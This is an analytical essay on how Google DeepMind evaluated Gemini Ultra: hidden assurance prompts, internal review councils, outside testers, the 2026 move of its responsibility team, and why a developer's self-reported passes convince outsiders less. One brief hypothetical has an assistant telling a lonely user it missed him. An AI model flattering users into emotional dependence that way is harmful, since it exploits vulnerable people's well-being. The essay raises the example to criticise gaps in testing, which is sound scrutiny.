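*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's approach to testing Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. All 19 authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and four of them (Weidinger, Gabriel, Isaac and Hendricks) are among the six people who worked on all three of the group's main publications.

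Google DeepMind's staff looked for risks in two ways. One was foresight, in which experts on the technology and experts on its social effects tried to predict what could go wrong. They drew on impact assessments of models still in development and on published research, including the 2023 framework and the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues at Google Research. The other was monitoring what happened after earlier systems came out. Staff learned from past releases that people would probably ask Gemini about medicine, jobs and current affairs, so they paid particular attention to its answers on those subjects.

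They then chose what to measure, guided by internal priorities and outside commitments, such as a voluntary pledge to the White House in 2023. Google DeepMind wrote rules for Gemini Ultra, and staff tested whether the model's answers broke them. Weidinger and colleagues name child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment among the areas the rules covered. They also mention privacy and help with biological weapons among the risks the company assessed.

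These areas overlap well with the taxonomy's entries on discrimination and misinformation, but the rules Weidinger and colleagues name do not mention dependence on a chatbot, lost jobs or electricity use. An assistant that tells Tom, who is lonely, that it missed him breaks none of them. The list may be incomplete, but the omission matters because staff who test only for broken rules will not find a harm that no rule covers.

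Two internal bodies could ask for more tests. The AGI Safety Council dealt with extreme risks. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, reviewed projects on ethical and safety grounds. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

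Weidinger and colleagues give one example of a review that changed the testing. With early models that handled images and video as well as text, staff found that they needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias, so researchers adopted some existing tests and developed others. For models of this kind, a tester can show a photograph of a stranger and ask what level of education the person has. Since a photograph doesn't show this, a confident reply suggests that the model is relying on a stereotype. The example is good evidence that internal reviews could change what the company measured, but Weidinger and colleagues describe no case in which a review delayed a release.

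### Tests the developers could not see

Google DeepMind used two kinds of test on Gemini. The people building it used development evaluations to check how each version was doing, and they could run these as often as they liked. A separate group ran assurance evaluations, with prompts the builders had never seen, to inform the decision about release.

The test prompts had to stay hidden because a model's builders could otherwise train it to do well on those prompts in particular. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 80 of 1,000 test prompts, and its builders train it for months with those prompts in view until the number falls to ten. The assurance group then tries 1,000 new prompts of the same difficulty and gets 60 bad answers. The model has improved by 20 answers in 1,000, not the 70 that the original prompts suggested. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and the 2023 framework had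 also recommended hiding the test prompts.

Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn how to interpret the assurance results it was about to receive. This was sensible, since a bad score is easier to explain away when no one has decided beforehand what counts as bad.

Most of the methods examined the model's answers. Staff used fixed benchmarks such as BBQ, which tests for bias with multiple-choice questions, and programs that imitated human raters but could check far more answers. Human testers attacked the model, changing tactics during the conversation. An internal committee reviewed studies that involved people, and testers who might see disturbing material got training, limits on their hours and the right to opt out. The company promised living-wage rates "for task attempts". That phrase suggests payment by the task, which the 2023 framework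 had advised against.

Outside organisations also tested the model. Weidinger and colleagues write that this outside testing produced insights that would have been hard to get otherwise, but they do not say what the insights were. They publish no test scores either, so readers learn how the company organised its testing but not how safe Gemini Ultra was.

### How far the testing went beyond the model

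The 2024 account repeats the framework's argument that testing the model alone is not enough. The table compares what Weidinger and colleagues report about Google's own models with the research they cite to show that wider studies are possible.

| Layer | Reported for Google's models | Research cited |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks, automatic scoring, attacks by human testers, hidden prompts | BBQ and other benchmarks |
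| Human interaction | Monitoring of user feedback after release, and a committee to review experiments on people, but no results | Experiments at several leading AI laboratories |
| Systemic impact | Gradual releases to track use, abuse and impact, but no results | Studies of Stack Overflow, jobs and environmental effects |

So in early 2024 the company's practice was strongest at the layer of the framework that its researchers considered insufficient. They seem to have known this, and they end by urging the field to "measure what matters, not what is easy to measure".

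The clearest later sign of change is that Google's safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro, a flagship product, included some results of a study of human interaction. These came from the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Akbulut also co-wrote the 2024 report on assistants, so the experiments are connected to the ethics group's research by more than similar vocabulary. The published results do not show whether a worse score would have changed the release.

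Isaac told the *Guardian*, according to Dagens, that evaluators of agents need to consider how a whole interaction unfolds as well as each answer. Dagens gives the example of a travel assistant that chooses flights, a hotel and insurance. Each choice might be defensible, yet together they could favour certain platforms or reveal private information. A tester who checked each answer against a list of rules could pass all of them. Isaac's remark shows that a senior member of staff understood the problem, but not that Google had changed how it tests Gemini.

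A partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, may lead the company to do more work on the outer layers. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced joint research on three subjects, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and "socioaffective misalignment", meaning behaviour that is bad for people's well-being even when the model follows its instructions correctly. Isaac and Larter say this research will build on Google DeepMind's earlier work, which presumably includes the 2025 paper on social reward hacking that Gabriel co-wrote.

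The third subject is the economy. Experts will score simulated versions of real tasks and sort them by features such as complexity, to help predict effects on employment. Under the framework, this is a forecast at the systemic impact layer, with the usual weaknesses of such forecasts. All of this was still at the planning stage in December 2025.

Google's broader claims are harder to assess. Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, write that the company's approach to responsible AI is "fully embedded" in research and product development. They describe testing that combines human expertise with automation, and monitoring that continues after launch. Their post gives no figures that would let an outsider check how fully embedded the approach is.

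### The reorganisations of 2024 and 2026

Google has twice moved the people who do this work, for reasons that are hard to reconcile. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety department, where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai expected the changes to clarify accountability and strengthen feedback between models, products and users. He also moved Google Research's model-building teams into Google DeepMind, which put the builders and many of their critics in the same organisation.

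The second change came during a larger reorganization. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), which described a company struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Les coulisses des changements au sein de la direction de Google*, Reuters reporter Kenrick Cai cites people who said Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging senior AI staff to concentrate on Gemini. Hassabis's deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over, and a Google spokesperson said he would have the final say on major decisions about DeepMind. According to two Reuters sources, employees learned at a staff meeting on 6 August that some teams would move from DeepMind to Google.

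Later that month Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had seen the internal email, reported that one of the departing groups was DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people. According to a summary of her story in the Shopifreaks newsletter, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the team would join global affairs, which handles Google's lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studying chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the move in early September.

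Staff told managers that the change would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats, and DIGITIMES specifically mentions cybersecurity threats in new models. These accounts probably all derive from the *Journal*'s story, so their agreement adds little evidence.

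Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that King also gave assurances about the team's access, computing resources, headcount and outside publications. Earlier in August, Reuters had asked Google about the structural changes and staff concerns, and Google declined to answer.

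Pichai argued in 2024 that evaluators work better when they are close to the people building the models. If so, the second move, which put them in another department, should make their work worse. Google can answer that the team can keep its access from any department, provided it still receives each new version of Gemini in time to test it. King's assurances therefore matter more than which department the team is in, but outsiders cannot easily check them. Useful evidence would include tests that the team runs during training and published findings that embarrass the company.

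The move could make the team more or less independent. DeepMind's leaders were under pressure to catch up with competitors, so some distance from them might make it easier to report bad news. But global affairs has its own interest in the results, because a colleague trying to persuade a government that Google's models need no further regulation will not welcome a study showing that they harm lonely people. The team may also lose some of its access.

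It may also separate researchers who study different kinds of harm. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2024 that established harms such as bias and emerging ones such as biological weapons call for much the same methods, and that the researchers who study them should not work separately. The responsibility team combined both kinds of work. In September, Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* still described Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on technical safety, as DeepMind researchers. If their colleagues stay there too, the two groups are now in separate departments.

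It is unclear whether the people who wrote the taxonomy and the report on assistants moved. A responsibility team of 90 could include some, all or none of those who still work for Google. Isaac's title, director of responsibility, is not enough to show that he is on that team.

Two weeks after the planned move, Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, led by Shane Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company. Its website opened with essays on subjects such as economic policy and the monitoring of AI reasoning. These essays can contribute to public debate, but the institute does not do the responsibility team's job of testing models before release.

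### Why a good result may not be believed

A company that tests its own model chooses the harms, the measurements and the pass mark, and decides what to publish. It also earns money if the model passes. Even if nobody lies, each choice can be reasonable and still favour release. For example, few managers will insist on a test of overreliance that their model fails if it passes an equally sound one.

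This hurts honest companies as well as careless ones. Suppose a woman thinks a new model has a 60% chance of being safe. If she knew that its developer would announce a pass only for a safe model, a pass would convince her. But she thinks there is an even chance that the developer would announce a pass whatever it found. Among 100 such models, the 60 safe ones would pass, and so would 20 of the 40 unsafe ones. A pass therefore raises the chance of safety, in her view, only from 60% to 75%. Even if the developer tested scrupulously, she can't tell that from its announcement.

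"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems", the 2023 paper that introduced the framework, addressed at least part of this problem. Its recommendations included secret tests, independent auditors, and having suitable institutions set thresholds for acceptable harm.

The procedure for Gemini Ultra met the first of these demands inside one company. Google calls the assurance tests "arm's-length", and the builders could not train on the prompts. But Google employed both the builders and the testers, had written the rules, and would decide on the release. Hiding the prompts prevents a model from being tuned to the test, but it does not stop an employer from leaving out tests it would rather not run.

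The larger gap is that Weidinger and colleagues do not report asking a citizens' panel, or any other public body, how many bad answers on child safety or harassment would be too many. Google's voluntary commitments gave outsiders some influence over which subjects it tested. But as in four-party alignment, the developer was still both one of the parties and the judge of whether the balance between them was fair.

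Evaluators can also have two jobs. Richardson and King write that responsibility includes "enabling broad access" to AI as well as stopping bad outputs. This is a fair ethical point, since restricting a useful medical tool can hurt patients. But it is an awkward duty for an evaluator, because the company also makes money from wider access. An outsider who reads that a model struck "the right balance" cannot tell which consideration prevailed.

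### The case for testing from inside

A company without internal evaluators would probably be more dangerous than one with them. Weidinger and colleagues explain one reason with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people understand a technology's effects best after it has spread, when it has become hard to change. Tests during training come early enough to alter a model, but they require access to unfinished versions, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

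Insiders also know which areas to examine. Google's staff concentrated on medicine, jobs and current affairs because they had seen how people used earlier models. An independent auditor would have had to guess or ask the company. The review that led to new tests of image bias also took place while the models were still under development.

Google also had to give outside testers computing power and engineering support, and find a way to let them use the model without giving them the model itself. The tests may need to be kept private, because published prompts can leak into training data. Weidinger and colleagues point to a solution in which outsiders can examine a benchmark without its questions reaching the model's developers.

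Outside evaluators also vary in how independent they are. A small testing company that depends on a developer for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Google DeepMind is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, which helped to fund the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. The researchers gave their funders no authority over the trial's design, a safeguard that an internal team would find hard to copy.

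The best argument for inside evaluators is therefore that they find problems early. A developer's own tests are stronger evidence when they find a problem than when they find none, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its product. Convincing the public requires an outside evaluator who can choose the tests, see enough of the model to run them properly, and publish without permission.

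Google's arrangement with AISI partly addresses the problem of Google judging itself. Isaac and Larter say that the institute has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, and that private groups such as Apollo Research helped to test Gemini 3. AISI is a more credible examiner than a contractor because, as a government institute, it does not need Google's business. But the new agreement is for research, with shared models and joint publications. Isaac and Larter do not say whether AISI may publish a finding that Google dislikes, or what Google must do if a model fails.

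Hassabis went further in an essay for the DeepMind Institute. According to Cadena 3, he proposed a US-led standards body to which developers would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. If the system worked, passing could become a condition of release in the United States. The body would first design its tests with AI companies, then develop independent ones and keep them secret so that laboratories could not adapt their models to them. The assurance evaluation of 2024 also used hidden prompts, but under this proposal an outside body would hold them. That answers the credibility objection much better, though companies would still influence the tests in the early years, when the body was establishing its practices.

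Thirty days would be enough to run benchmarks and attacks, and perhaps a manipulation experiment in which each person has a single conversation, but not to find out whether people like Tom give up their choirs. The laboratory sessions in the biology trial alone took eight weeks. A body that could judge models only in the month before release would probably leave most studies of the outer layers to the developers, or to monitoring after release.
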